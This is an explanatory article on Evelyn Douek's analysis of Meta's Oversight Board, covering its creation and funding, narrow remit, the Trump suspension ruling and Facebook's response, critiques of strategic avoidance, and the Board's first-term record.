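# Evelyn Douek on the Meta Oversight Board

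## What is the Oversight Board, and what did Douek think it could do?

Evelyn Douek is a scholar at Stanford Law School who studies content moderation, which is how online platforms write and enforce rules on what people may post. She began publishing on Facebook's Oversight Board before it had any members, when she was a doctoral candidate at Harvard, and has followed it since.

The Oversight Board reviews a small selection of the decisions that Meta (called Facebook until 2021) makes about posts and accounts on its platforms. Its part-time members are mostly lawyers, journalists, human rights advocates and former officials. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts.

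### Origin, money and powers

The idea came from Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard. At the end of January 2018 he sent a one-page proposal for a "Facebook Supreme Court" to Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, who passed it to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive. Accountable Tech's *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), a hostile but well-documented report from a campaign group, traces what followed. In April 2018 Facebook was being criticised over Russian interference in the 2016 US election, the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and hate speech in Myanmar. Zuckerberg told Vox that he could imagine a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", whose members would not work for Facebook and would "make the final judgment call on what should be acceptable speech". He announced a plan that November. Facebook published a draft charter in January 2019 and the final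 one in September. It missed its own deadline of naming the members by the end of 2019, and presented the first twenty on 6 May 2020.

Facebook alone picked the four co-chairs, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook's new oversight board* (2020). They were Jamal Greene, a law professor at Columbia; Michael McConnell, a former federal judge who teaches at Stanford; Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark; and Catalina Botero-Marino, a former special rapporteur for freedom of expression at the Organization of American States. The co-chairs and the company then chose the other sixteen members. Facebook would say only that this process had been "collaborative", so it was unclear whether the company could veto a candidate.

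Meta funds the Board through a trust. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, Harris (2019) announced on Facebook's behalf a first payment of $130 million into a trust under Delaware law, enough for about six years. The trustees approve the Board's budget and formally appoint and remove its members. Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board says such payments are irrevocable and that the trust can spend them only on running the Board, but Meta can still stop making new ones. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that the company had cut its funding significantly that year and had told members it might end it after 2028. The following month, a co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced more funding to carry the Board through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With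 Additional Funding*. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, put the sum at $13 million. In 2024, Meta had pledged at least $30 million a year.

A panel of five members hears each case and upholds or reverses what the company did with a particular post. The company must carry out the decision unless doing so would break the law. The bylaws say Facebook will also treat identical posts in a parallel context the same way, if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board can also make recommendations on the company's policies, which Meta must answer within 60 days but may reject. The case decisions are "binding" only in the sense that the company has promised to follow them. As the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose remarked when the members were announced, "no legal or financial mechanism" stops Zuckerberg from ignoring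 the Board.

### Two hopes that Douek rejected

Douek's main early account of the Board, *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (Douek, 2019), appeared in October of that year, while she was still working from the draft charter. She starts by ruling out two things that people wanted from the Board.

One was fairness to individual users. Politicians, academics and campaigners had long asked Facebook for due process, meaning a hearing, an explanation and a way to correct mistakes. An appeal body could hear too few cases to provide this for most users. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook received nearly 25 million requests to reconsider a moderation decision, or around 275,000 a day. It also received more than a million reports of rule-breaking posts daily, and 30,000 people worked on enforcing the rules. Even a board that decided one case every day would reach only about one appeal in 275,000. By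 mid-2022, the actual Board had received more than a million appeals and issued 25 case decisions. Its rulings would also be hard to apply across the system, because the moderators who make the first decisions are scattered around the world and have seconds to make each one. Douek also noticed that neither Zuckerberg's announcement nor the draft charter mentioned due process.

The other hope, closer to Zuckerberg's idea of a Supreme Court, was that the Board would settle what people everywhere may say. The obstacle is that countries disagree about speech. Holocaust denial is a crime in several countries but lawful in the United States. American lawyers tend to put free speech first, while German and South African law start from human dignity. A national court can rule on such matters and expect the losing side to obey, partly because it applies a constitution that the country adopted for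 itself, whereas Facebook's users have never adopted one.

A varied membership would not close the gap, since the forty seats then planned were too few to give one to each of Africa's 54 countries. The draft charter's values of "voice, safety, equity, dignity, equality and privacy" would not close it either, because they conflict in hard cases. "A list that includes everything prioritizes nothing," Douek writes. She does want Facebook to state its priorities, so that the Board has something to interpret. But if Zuckerberg ranked voice above dignity, a user who disagreed would have little reason to feel bound by his ranking.

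### Why a company would limit its own power

Zuckerberg controls Facebook as founder, chief executive, chairman and majority shareholder, and nobody could make him share that control. To explain why he might do so anyway, Douek turns to research on courts in authoritarian states, where scholars have long puzzled over why dictators tolerate judges with some independence. She uses "authoritarian" as a description, not as an insult, to mean that the executive faces no formal internal check, which is ordinary in a company. She thinks four of the reasons dictators tolerate such judges also apply to Facebook.

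Douek puts legitimacy first. She uses the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon's idea of sociological legitimacy, which is the extent to which people regard an institution's decisions as worthy of respect even when they disagree with them. Even a wrong decision can be legitimate in this sense. A regime with this legitimacy spends less on force, and a platform with it loses fewer users and advertisers over an unpopular decision. Douek gives the example of Egypt under Nasser, which strengthened its courts to calm investors who were moving their capital abroad. Facebook was starting from a low point, with only 31% of US adults in a Pew survey having a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in social media companies to decide which offensive content to remove. That made the Board's task easier in one respect, since it only had to improve on a bad reputation.

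A second motive is to prevent regulation, or at least to shape it. Facebook, Google and Twitter introduced tools that disclose who pays for political advertisements. The Honest Ads Act, a US bill that would have required such disclosure, then made little progress, even though reporters kept finding faults in Facebook's tool. A 2019 report for the French government recommended a model of regulation that built on the platforms' own reforms, citing Facebook's progress as one reason.

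The Board could also shield Facebook from blame. Some decisions will anger a large group of people whichever way they go, and a court lets a ruler say that the matter is out of his hands. Douek gives the example of segregated hotels and restaurants in the United States, many of which lobbied for the civil rights laws that would force them to desegregate. Segregation lost them black customers, but ending it voluntarily would have hurt their standing with prejudiced neighbours. Under the law, desegregating became a matter of compliance rather than a social statement. Facebook could present the Board's rulings in the same way, and in January 2021 it referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the Board.

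The last reason is better enforcement of existing rules. Autocrats use administrative courts to find out which officials are ignoring orders, because people with grievances bring the evidence at their own expense. Facebook could similarly learn from appeals where its contractors and software make mistakes. Given the numbers involved, Douek considers this only a side benefit.

Douek acknowledges that the comparison also exposes a problem. Mark Tushnet, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, observed that a ruler who can rewrite the constitution at will cannot make a believable promise to obey it. Facebook can likewise disregard the Board or close it down. The Board does not restrain the company while it serves the company's interests, and the company can drop it if those interests change. Douek never fully resolves this dilemma. She replies that breaking a heavily publicized promise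 would badly damage Facebook's reputation, and that the Board could do useful work even if the company kept final authority.

### Exposing blind spots and giving reasons

Douek thinks that useful work consists of two functions. She takes the first from Rosalind Dixon, another comparative constitutional lawyer, who argues that courts can clear blockages in lawmaking. Some blockages are blind spots, which arise when people write a rule in a hurry and fail to foresee where it will apply. Others are inertia, where a poor rule survives because nobody has time to change it or nobody can agree on a replacement. Facebook's Community Standards, its public rules on permitted content, had both problems. The company wrote the early versions haphazardly as it expanded abroad and revised them mostly after scandals, usually in the Western press. It left the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones alone until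 other platforms removed him. A reviewer who applies a rule to a particular case, after the event, can see effects that the drafters missed, and a ruling gives the company an occasion to reconsider the rule.

The second function is public reasoning, which means publishing reasons that people with different values could still accept as a fair basis for a rule. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. Douek supports it with the work of psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people judge an authority's legitimacy more by how it treats them than by whether they win.

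She offers two cases. When Facebook finally banned Jones, many people who had wanted him gone still complained, because the company didn't clearly explain its reasons or its timing. Leaked emails showed executives arguing over whether one post met a "threshold for deletion" that no public document defined. In the second case, Twitter did explain its decision. It had suspended David Neiwert, who writes about the far right, because his profile picture was the cover of his own book, which showed Ku Klux Klan hoods. Twitter staff told him that the company allows no such images in profile pictures, where they are especially prominent. He still thought the rule was wrong for his case, but he changed the picture. Twitter persuaded Neiwert in a private conversation, so his case shows the value of explaining a decision to the person it affects. It is rather thin evidence that published opinions would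 have the same effect on millions of strangers.

Douek also sees difficulties. Courts can rely on lawyers' shared standards for what makes a good argument, which the Board and its readers would lack. There are no agreed global norms to reason from, and international human rights law is neither universally endorsed nor settled on questions such as hate speech. Facebook also has no theory of what speech on its platform is for. Promoting democratic self-government is an odd purpose for a business, the company has disclaimed any role as an arbiter of truth, and respect for individual autonomy is hard to reconcile with removing posts every day.

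Douek argues that both functions call for weak-form review, which is judicial-style review in which the body under review can answer or override the reviewer. Britain has a version of it. The US Supreme Court is the standard example of the strong form, because legislatures find it very hard to undo its constitutional rulings. The legal scholar Thomas Kadri had objected that if Facebook could overrule the Board whenever it liked, the talk of accountability would be overblown. Douek thinks this objection is too simple, because a ruling that Facebook rejects has still exposed the blind spot, and the company would come under pressure to explain its refusal in public, which is itself public reasoning.

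She has further reasons for preferring the weak form:

- Speech disputes often set one person's rights against another's. A young institution with no store of goodwill, which cannot represent most of the people it affects, should be slow to claim finality in them.
- Knowledge about online speech changes fast. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019 Facebook was revising its policies by the day, and an earlier ruling that, say, sharing a link can never be hate speech would have tied its hands.
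- Facebook would override a ruling that did it fundamental damage anyway, so it is better to design for that than to pretend otherwise.
- A company that keeps the last word may agree to let the reviewer look at more.

This arrangement is worse for minorities, whom courts protect partly by being hard to overrule. Douek admits this, but answers that Facebook would defeat its own purpose of shedding blame if it overturned rulings merely because they were unpopular. She is predicting how Facebook will respond to its incentives, so minorities still have no guarantee of protection.

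### The narrow remit

Of these arguments for weak-form review, Douek calls the bargain over scope the critical practical one. Under that bargain, Facebook would keep its power to override the Board and in return give it a broad remit. Facebook kept the right to refuse any recommendation but gave the Board a narrow remit.

In her 2019 article, Douek identifies two omissions from the Board's scope as the most important. The first is the ranking algorithm, which determines how many people see a post. Facebook was increasingly using it to show "borderline" material to fewer people. Users usually learn when Facebook removes a post, but may never find out that it has reduced the post's audience. If the Board reviewed only removals, Douek writes in a passage that Accountable Tech quotes, "Facebook could simply downrank hard cases rather than taking them down completely." She asks that the Board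 review ranking decisions that enforce lines in the Community Standards, not the whole algorithm. The second omission is political advertising. Facebook's checks had blocked advertisements from news sites but approved some that journalists had bought in the names of sitting senators. Facebook replied during its consultation that both were "important issues" beyond the Board's scope. Ranking and advertising are also the core of its business, and Douek points out that authoritarian rulers often leave judges independent but keep them away from whatever matters most to the regime.

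The Board also cannot order Facebook to break local law, so a government can put a subject outside the Board's power by making that kind of speech illegal. If Facebook alone decides whether it removed a post for legal reasons, the company can keep a removal from the Board by attributing it to the law.

The bylaws of January 2020 also excluded WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram's private messages, Marketplace and intellectual property disputes. At first, users could appeal only when Facebook had taken their content down. Appeals against posts the company had left up, the source of many of its worst scandals, were delayed "principally for technical reasons", according to Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs. The Board began accepting these appeals in April 2021. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, records that ranking, political advertising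 and compliance with local law stayed outside the Board's remit.

Douek wrote about the Board again in May 2020, days after Facebook named its members, in an essay titled "What Kind of Oversight Board Have You Given Us?" The Berkman Klein Center (2020), an internet research centre at Harvard, reproduced the essay's closing lines. She wrote that the Board might become a Supreme Court after all, or a "local court, Potemkin court, or ad hoc consultant", and that the members would have "their work cut out for them" to make its oversight meaningful.

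### Cautious optimism and its critics

In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) excerpted the same month, Douek called herself "cautiously optimistic". She said that private companies should not make such decisions alone and answer to nobody, but that heavy government control of speech could do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. She saw the Board as an attempt at a "third, least-worst option".

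Others saw the Board as a public relations exercise. Columbia Journalism Review's *Experts weigh in on Facebook's new Oversight Board* (2020) reprints a passage in which the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan predicted that the Board would have "no influence over anything that really matters in the world", because it had no power over advertising, surveillance or disinformation campaigns. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, doubted that part-time legal scholars could help with the daily trade-off between missing bad posts and removing good ones. Emily Bell, who directs a centre for digital journalism at Columbia, worried that by recruiting so many experts in human rights and constitutional law, the company "buys up potential dissent or criticism". David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, answered that he would be shocked if the members he knew kept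 quiet, and that their reputations would make their decisions harder to ignore.

The harshest criticism came in a commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried under the title *Facebook's long-awaited oversight board is a clever sham*. It argues that Facebook profits both from objectionable content and from looking responsible, and that it designed the Board so that the content stays up and someone else takes the blame. The original rules partly supported this charge. Users could appeal only removals, so their appeals could lead the Board to restore posts but never to take them down. The April 2021 change removed most of that imbalance.

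Douek and these critics largely agreed on the facts. She too thought Facebook was acting out of self-interest, and her complaint about ranking and advertising is nearly the same as Vaidhyanathan's. But the critics judged the Board against the overall harm Facebook does, most of which the Board could not address. In 2019 Douek compared it with the "haphazard, opaque process" by which the company was already making its rules, and by that standard she thought the Board showed "real promise".

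## Did the Board decide the hardest cases?

The Board received its most prominent case, about Donald Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts, within months of starting work. Douek wrote about it at every stage.

### The suspension and the referral

On 6 January 2021 a mob broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes from the presidential election. Five people died. The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension* gives the timeline of Trump's posts. At 4:21 that afternoon, during the riot, he posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home, repeated his claim that the election had been stolen, and added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it 80 minutes later. At 6:07 he wrote of "great patriots" in a statement that ended "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed that within eight minutes and blocked him from posting for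 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely and for at least the next two weeks". He had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram.

Douek (2021) published *The Facebook Oversight Board Should Review Trump's Suspension* on 11 January on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. She wrote that Trump's posts that week were arguably no worse than many earlier ones, but that the Democrats were now about to control both the presidency and Congress, and so would be Facebook's next regulators. Even if the suspension was right, she argued, people had reason to wonder whose interests it served. Trump could not appeal because the Board's bylaws did not cover the suspension of a whole account, so only Facebook could bring the case.

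Douek took seriously the objection that the Trump case was a one-off, and that the Board would use up its standing on a ruling that wouldn't help with later cases. She replied that other political leaders had incited violence on Facebook and more would do so, and that the company would have to decide each time how much weight to give to events outside its platform. She also singled out the open-ended penalty, which she had never seen Facebook use before. Trump's return seemed to depend on how Zuckerberg felt after Joe Biden's inauguration.

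Facebook referred Trump's suspension to the Board on 21 January, the day after Biden took office. Douek (2021) explained in *Facebook Has Referred Trump’s Suspension to Its Oversight Board* that the company asked whether it had been right to suspend him indefinitely, and that it had to follow the Board's answer. It also asked for advice on suspending political leaders in general, but it could reject that advice. Douek thought the advice mattered more. Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, still had his account although he had suggested that drug dealers should face summary execution.

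### The ruling of 5 May 2021

The Board upheld the suspension. It found that both posts, made while the violence was still happening, broke Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence. It then applied a three-part test from international human rights law, which it uses to judge Facebook's restrictions on speech. That law is based on treaties and written mainly to bind states. Under the test, a restriction must rest on a clear and accessible rule, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to the harm.

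The Board judged proportionality using six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, UN-supported guidance on incitement: context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the words, their reach, and the imminence of harm. It said it could not be conclusive about Trump's intent, but that he probably knew or should have known his words risked encouraging violence. It found that the other factors all indicated a severe violation.

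The suspension's indefinite length did not meet the requirement of a clear rule. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Its rules did not mention indefinite suspension, and Facebook gave the Board no earlier example of one. The Board therefore gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty based on the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm. The Board wrote that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a penalty without standards and then referring the case to the Board.

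A minority of members wanted to set minimum conditions for Trump's return. For example, they wanted Facebook to confirm that he had stopped making the kind of unfounded election fraud claims that led to his suspension, and to try to get him to withdraw his praise for the rioters. The majority preferred to give its guidance as recommendations.

### Douek's criticism

Douek (2021) responded the same day in *It's Not Over. The Oversight Board’s Trump Decision Is Just the Start*. She agreed with the Board about the missing rules and wrote that, without them, Zuckerberg could have made the decision on little more than a coin toss. She also learned from the ruling that Facebook's reviewers or software had marked 20 of Trump's posts as violations before the company decided that they were not, and that Facebook had entirely declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including how its news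 feed had affected the visibility of his posts.

She credited the Board with settling some disputes by finding that political leaders must follow the same rules as other users, that Facebook may consider what happens off its platform, and that the First Amendment does not govern a private company. On the main point, however, she wrote that the Board's "job was to constrain Facebook's discretion, and it pretty comprehensively refused." It did not say, she wrote, how far beyond its own platform Facebook should look, how law written for states should apply to a company, or whether a permanent ban could ever be proportionate. She thought its worst failure was that it "almost entirely ducked" the question about political leaders and mentioned no other leader's account.

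Douek offered two explanations. The formalist explanation was that the members sincerely believed their role was limited to checking Facebook's decisions against its rules, values and human rights commitments. The realist explanation was that they were postponing a contentious decision to protect the Board's own standing, which this reference calls strategic avoidance. A Pew poll published that day had found Americans almost evenly split on whether Trump should return to social media, so any final answer would have angered many people. Douek had some sympathy for a young institution facing that choice, but observed that the members received six-figure pay partly because they had agreed to be unpopular.

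A day later, she made the argument to a wider audience in The Atlantic's *Facebook's Made-Up Court Is Better Than No Court at All* (2021). The First Amendment keeps American lawmakers from making most decisions about online speech, and other democracies are wary of making them in detail, so private bodies will keep writing most of Facebook's rules. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2021) excerpted, Douek complained that the Board had "passed up an opportunity to lay out specific principles", although as a non-government body it could give guidance that governments cannot. She still preferred the Board to leaving everything to Zuckerberg. The week before, it had criticised Facebook for wrongly removing a post critical of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi.

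Some of this goes too far, because the Board's recommendations do address political leaders. The Board said that if a head of state repeatedly posts messages that risk harm, Facebook should suspend the account for a fixed period, long enough to deter misconduct and protect against imminent harm. Before the suspension ends, Facebook should check whether the risk has receded, and impose another if it has not. The penalty "may, in appropriate cases, include account or page deletion", so the Board did accept that a permanent ban can be justified. But it did not specify how many violations should lead to a penalty, how long a suspension should last, or what would show that the danger had passed.

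### The case for sending the decision back

The Board argued that Facebook's role is to create penalties and the Board's is to test them. This defence has considerable merit. If the members had invented, say, a five-year ban for Trump, they would have punished him under an unpublished rule, which was the fault they had just found in Facebook. Returning the case to Facebook also resembles the weak-form review that Douek recommended in 2019.

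Douek replied that the Board had copied the restraint of courts without having their reasons for it. Judges leave policy to legislatures because voters can punish legislators, but Facebook's users have no comparable power over Zuckerberg. She also thought the Board was a little unfair to Facebook about the indefinite suspension, which the company had left open partly because it was waiting for the ruling.

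Douek's earlier argument for weak-form review also supports her position here. Facebook could refuse any recommendation, so the Board could have proposed precise standards without imposing them. Douek thought the minority was right. Its approach would have met both concerns, because Facebook would still have chosen the penalty but would have had some minimum conditions to work from.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, was more interested in how the ruling changed the Board's powers. Facebook had designed the Board to approve or reject its decisions. In *Yes, Facebook’s Oversight Board upheld Trump’s suspension*, Persily (2021) argued that the Board had now given itself "a new kind of remand power", meaning it could send a case back, as an appeal court does to a lower one. Douek, by contrast, saw the Board declining to use a power it already had. Persily agreed with her that the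 ruling had limits. He thought that human rights principles did not answer the question in the Trump case, and that the Board would eventually have to decide for itself what they meant. The new power was also fairly weak, because the Board did not require Facebook to bring the revised penalty back for approval.

Other commentators doubted that the principles Douek wanted could exist. Barthold (2021), in *Facebook Oversight Board*, argued that moderation means weighing values such as free speech and public order, so that in the cases worth discussing no answer is objectively right. On this view, the Board's long lists of factors do little to explain its results. A more sympathetic assessment on the legal commentary site Verdict (2021) argued that the Board had asked for something impossible, clear rules that also take careful account of context. These are good objections to anyone who expects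 principles to decide every case, but they are less effective against Douek, whose argument for public reasoning already assumes such disagreement.

### Facebook's response

Facebook answered on 4 June 2021, well before its six-month deadline. *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years* (Clegg, 2021) set the suspension at two years from 7 January, the highest penalty under new rules for exceptional cases. At the end of that period, Facebook would ask experts whether the risk to public safety had receded, and would extend the suspension if a serious risk remained. That procedure is close to the one the Board had recommended, which is some evidence that the ruling constrained Facebook more than Douek had allowed. Clegg also said that Facebook would fully implement 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations, adopt one in part and take no further action on one, and that it was still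 assessing the other two.

In *Facebook's Responses in the Trump Case*, Douek (2021) examined the 20-page document behind those figures and called the responses "underwhelming". Facebook had counted a statement that it was working to improve its automated tools as full implementation, though it gave no deadline or measure of success. Its new account of how it penalises users was more detailed than anything it had published before, but the policy on restricting accounts used the word "may" eight times. Douek also noted drily that the two-year suspension would end before the next presidential election.

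Press coverage focused on Facebook's decision to stop presuming that politicians' posts are newsworthy, a presumption that could keep a post up even when it broke the rules. Douek expected little to change. Facebook would still weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm, could still consider who was speaking, and still exempted politicians' claims from fact-checking. The company also admitted applying the newsworthiness exception to Trump's account twice, after telling the Board it never had. Douek held the Board partly responsible for the vague result, because it had told Facebook to treat all users alike, protect political speech and be wary of leaders' influence without saying how much each should count.

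Facebook's response about its own part in the events disappointed Douek most. The Board had asked for a comprehensive review, an "open reflection", of how the company might have contributed to the narrative of electoral fraud and to the tensions that led to the riot. BuzzFeed had reported that an internal study already existed. Facebook pointed to its partnerships with independent researchers, offered them more data, and promised to keep cooperating with government investigations, but did not commit to any further public review. It said that responsibility for 6 January lay with "the insurrectionists and those who encouraged them". Douek accepted that Facebook did not bear all or perhaps even most of the blame, but thought it should have added to the public record. The refusal looks worse because Facebook had already declined to answer questions about its news feed.

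An analysis on Just Security, another legal website, similarly found that Facebook was willing to make some changes but not to engage with the most far-reaching recommendations. The Board said it was "encouraged", which Douek thought too generous. On a podcast that the Berkman Klein Center excerpted, she said there "weren't a lot" of recommendations on which Facebook had done more than the bare minimum.

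### Reinstatement and settlement

Douek had guessed that the case might return to the Board in 2023. Instead, Clegg announced on 25 January of that year that Trump could come back (Wagner and Niquette, 2023). He said the risk to public safety "has sufficiently receded" (Michigan Public, 2023). The Oversight Board (2023) responded with a statement rather than a ruling. By 9 February, Meta had restored Trump's access and warned that further violations would bring a suspension of one month to two years (The Washington Times, 2023). Meta thus used its own procedure to decide whether the danger had passed.

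Trump had sued Facebook and Zuckerberg over the suspension. In January 2025, days after he began his second term, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle. A company spokesman confirmed the sum and said about $22 million would go to Trump's presidential library, according to Michigan Public's *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). Miller and Madhani's *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit* (2025) reported from unnamed sources that Trump had raised the lawsuit when Zuckerberg came to dinner the previous November, and that two months of negotiations followed.

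A settlement does not show that the suspension was unlawful, and the Board's finding that it was justified still stands. But the payment revives the suspicion that led Douek to call for a review. Although the timing does not prove a motive in either case, Facebook suspended Trump when his opponents were about to take power, and Meta paid him after he had regained it.

### Was avoidance a pattern?

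By 2024 Douek had concluded that the Trump ruling was the start of a habit. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) argued that in the most difficult cases the Board readily tells Meta it did something wrong but is much less eager to say what would be right. She had also changed her mind about a comparison lawyers liked to make with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down laws while finding that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute. In 2021 she had told lawyers to drop the comparison because nobody doubted the Board's power to decide. Now she thought it apt because the Supreme Court had protected itself from political attack by declining to act.

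Douek also cites the Board's advice on COVID-19 misinformation. In July 2022, Meta asked the Board whether its measures against such misinformation were still appropriate, now that the pandemic had changed. In April 2023, the Board advised Meta to keep its policy for the time being and to begin reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing, in consultation with a wider range of people. Douek retorts that Meta had asked the Board to do that reassessment.

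That seems a little harsh. "Keep the policy for now" is a provisional answer, and a board made up largely of lawyers, journalists and former officials is poorly placed to judge 80 medical claims one by one. It could call on outside experts, but so could Meta, which would have to keep the list up to date afterwards. The Board's proper role was to decide how likely and how serious a harm must be before a company removes a false claim, and it could do that without ruling on any of the 80. Of Douek's examples, this one looks most like a reasonable demand for better process.

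The Gender Identity and Nudity cases, two Instagram appeals that the Board decided together in January 2023, are harder to defend. They raised one of the oldest disputes in content moderation, over how Meta should treat bare nipples. A general ban on adult nudity suits many users and keeps pornography from flooding the platform, but it also stigmatises breastfeeding and falls hardest on women, LGBTQ people and societies where people traditionally go bare-chested. Douek writes that no state could impose so broad a ban under international human rights law, so someone has to explain how much further than a state a company may go to offer the product it wants.

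The Board had to rule on the posts, but on the policy it told Meta to assess the effects on human rights and then define "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" for its whole approach to adult nudity and sexual activity. An assessment might have shown whom the rule was hurting and how often, but not how Meta should weigh those harms against its commercial reasons for the rule. A board with so many human rights specialists was better qualified than Meta to propose a way to do that. Douek's charge that the Board avoided the question is persuasive in this case.

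It is less clear whether the avoidance was strategic. Douek describes the nudity question as lower-profile than the other two. If the Board returned policy questions to Meta even when less public anger was at stake, its members may simply have believed what they wrote in 2021, that making the rules is Meta's job. Douek's account of the Board's incentives to avoid these questions makes the realist explanation plausible, but the rulings fit the formalist one about as well.

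Three examples are also weak evidence of a "regular practice", and Douek does not count how often the Board gave a direct answer. She suspects that it also avoids controversy when choosing appeals, since it never has to take a case it does not want. But in one ruling she cites, the Board gave the kind of specific answer about a sitting leader that she had looked for and not found in the Trump case. In June 2023 it overruled Meta's decision to leave up a post by Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, and called for the suspension of his accounts.

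## What did the Board achieve in its first term, and where did it fall short?

The Board's founding members completed their first three-year term in 2023, and the trustees reappointed everyone who wanted to stay. Douek reviewed that term in her 2024 article, using case decisions up to 30 June 2023. She wrote in a shorter essay, *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, that the Board had "in many ways defied its skeptics". But she finds its published statistics flattering and its legal reasoning thin.

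### Independence and reform

Many critics expected Meta to control a body it had created and paid for. Douek thinks the Board largely answered that worry in its first term, at least within its narrow remit. In one of the first cases, Instagram had removed a post about breast cancer symptoms. The company restored the post, admitted the mistake and argued that the Board should drop the case. The Board refused, because the company could otherwise escape review by correcting any error the Board found. As a result, Meta has to answer questions and receive recommendations even in cases it has conceded.

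In May 2021 the Board went further in a case about protests supporting the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It overturned a removal because the Community Standard behind it did not comply with international human rights law. The charter only requires the Board to "pay particular attention" to human rights norms on free expression, so the Board was judging Facebook's rules by a standard that the company had not clearly authorized it to use. The Board's recommendations were also broader than Facebook had planned for, and the company said in 2021 that several would take months or years of investment.

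Campaigners had sought some of the resulting reforms for years. Palestinian users had long complained that Facebook removed too many of their posts. In September 2021, in a case about a shared Al Jazeera news post, the Board recommended an independent examination of the company's moderation of content about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR, which concluded a year later that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

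Meta also agreed to tell users when it removed their posts at a government's informal request, and to publish how many such requests it received. It has since worked on notices about formal requests, in which a government reports that a post breaks local law. Meta reported that the rate at which users received these notices rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

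Douek thinks the Board improved most in how it thought about moderation. In its early decisions, it examined single posts in great detail. In one case it compared slightly different translations of a post from Myanmar, and in another it tried to infer what a user had meant by sharing a meme. Writing on Lawfare in January 2021, Douek described the first batch of decisions as ambitious and perhaps impractical, since a company that makes millions of moderation decisions a day cannot give each post that kind of attention. The Board later began to use individual mistakes to find faults in the system that produced them.

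In a 2022 case, the Board considered a cartoon of police violence in Colombia that a human reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of banned images. Meta's software had then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. Restoring one copy would have left the fault in place, so the Board asked Meta to recheck any banked image if users often won appeals against its removal. According to the Board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks and a mechanism to detect sudden spikes in wrongful matches.

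Meta resisted on several of the most sensitive subjects. Besides refusing the review of its role before 6 January, it declined to publish a report on how it had enforced its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic and, against the Board's wishes, withdrew a request for advice about the war in Ukraine.

### Misleading answers about cross-check

The Board depends on Meta for information. Meta fully answered 86% of the Board's questions in 2022, and the Board published some of those answers in its decisions, including details of the image banks. But Meta can decline a question if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need the answer, and the Board cannot force it to disclose anything.

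The Board learned how much this mattered from cross-check, a programme that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them. The Board had asked about the programme during the Trump case. According to Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022), the problems became prominent only when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. The programme had grown to cover millions of accounts. The Board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and the company asked it for advice on cross-check in September 2021. The Board published its opinion in December 2022.

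Douek notes that the Board had failed to detect the problem itself and could impose no penalty beyond a public rebuke. But misleading the Board became a news story in its own right, which she thinks was a significant reason for the referral. The company had made itself easier to embarrass by creating an official body that it owed honest answers.

In its five-year report, the Oversight Board says that Meta's cross-check programme disadvantaged ordinary users and that Meta has addressed the bias. The programme still has gaps. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), Meta wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and in October 2026 the Board asked why cross-check had not covered the account.

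The Board also invites public comments on its cases, which gives outsiders a say they previously lacked. It received 9,666 comments on the Trump case but only 245 on all its cases in the second half of 2023, and most comments come from wealthier and English-speaking regions. Douek usually cannot tell whether the comments make any difference, because the Board tends only to summarise them in a paragraph. In the Gender Identity and Nudity cases, however, the Board explained that comments, many from trans and non-binary people, had helped persuade it that Meta's policy affected some groups more than others.

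### What the statistics leave out

Douek shows that several of the impressive figures at the start of the Board's annual reports mean less than they seem to. In 2022 the Board received an average of 3,537 appeals a day, which it presented as a sign of continuing demand for independent review. In the last quarter of that year, Meta each day acted on about 35.6 million items and received 140,598 internal appeals. So the Board received only about 2.5 appeals for every 100 made to Meta.

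Appeals to the Board equal about 0.01% of everything Meta acted on, or one in 10,000. Douek's article gives this share as 0.0001%, apparently because she did not convert the proportion, 0.0001, into a percentage. The true share is below 0.01% because users can also appeal when Meta leaves a post up, and the 35.6 million does not include those decisions.

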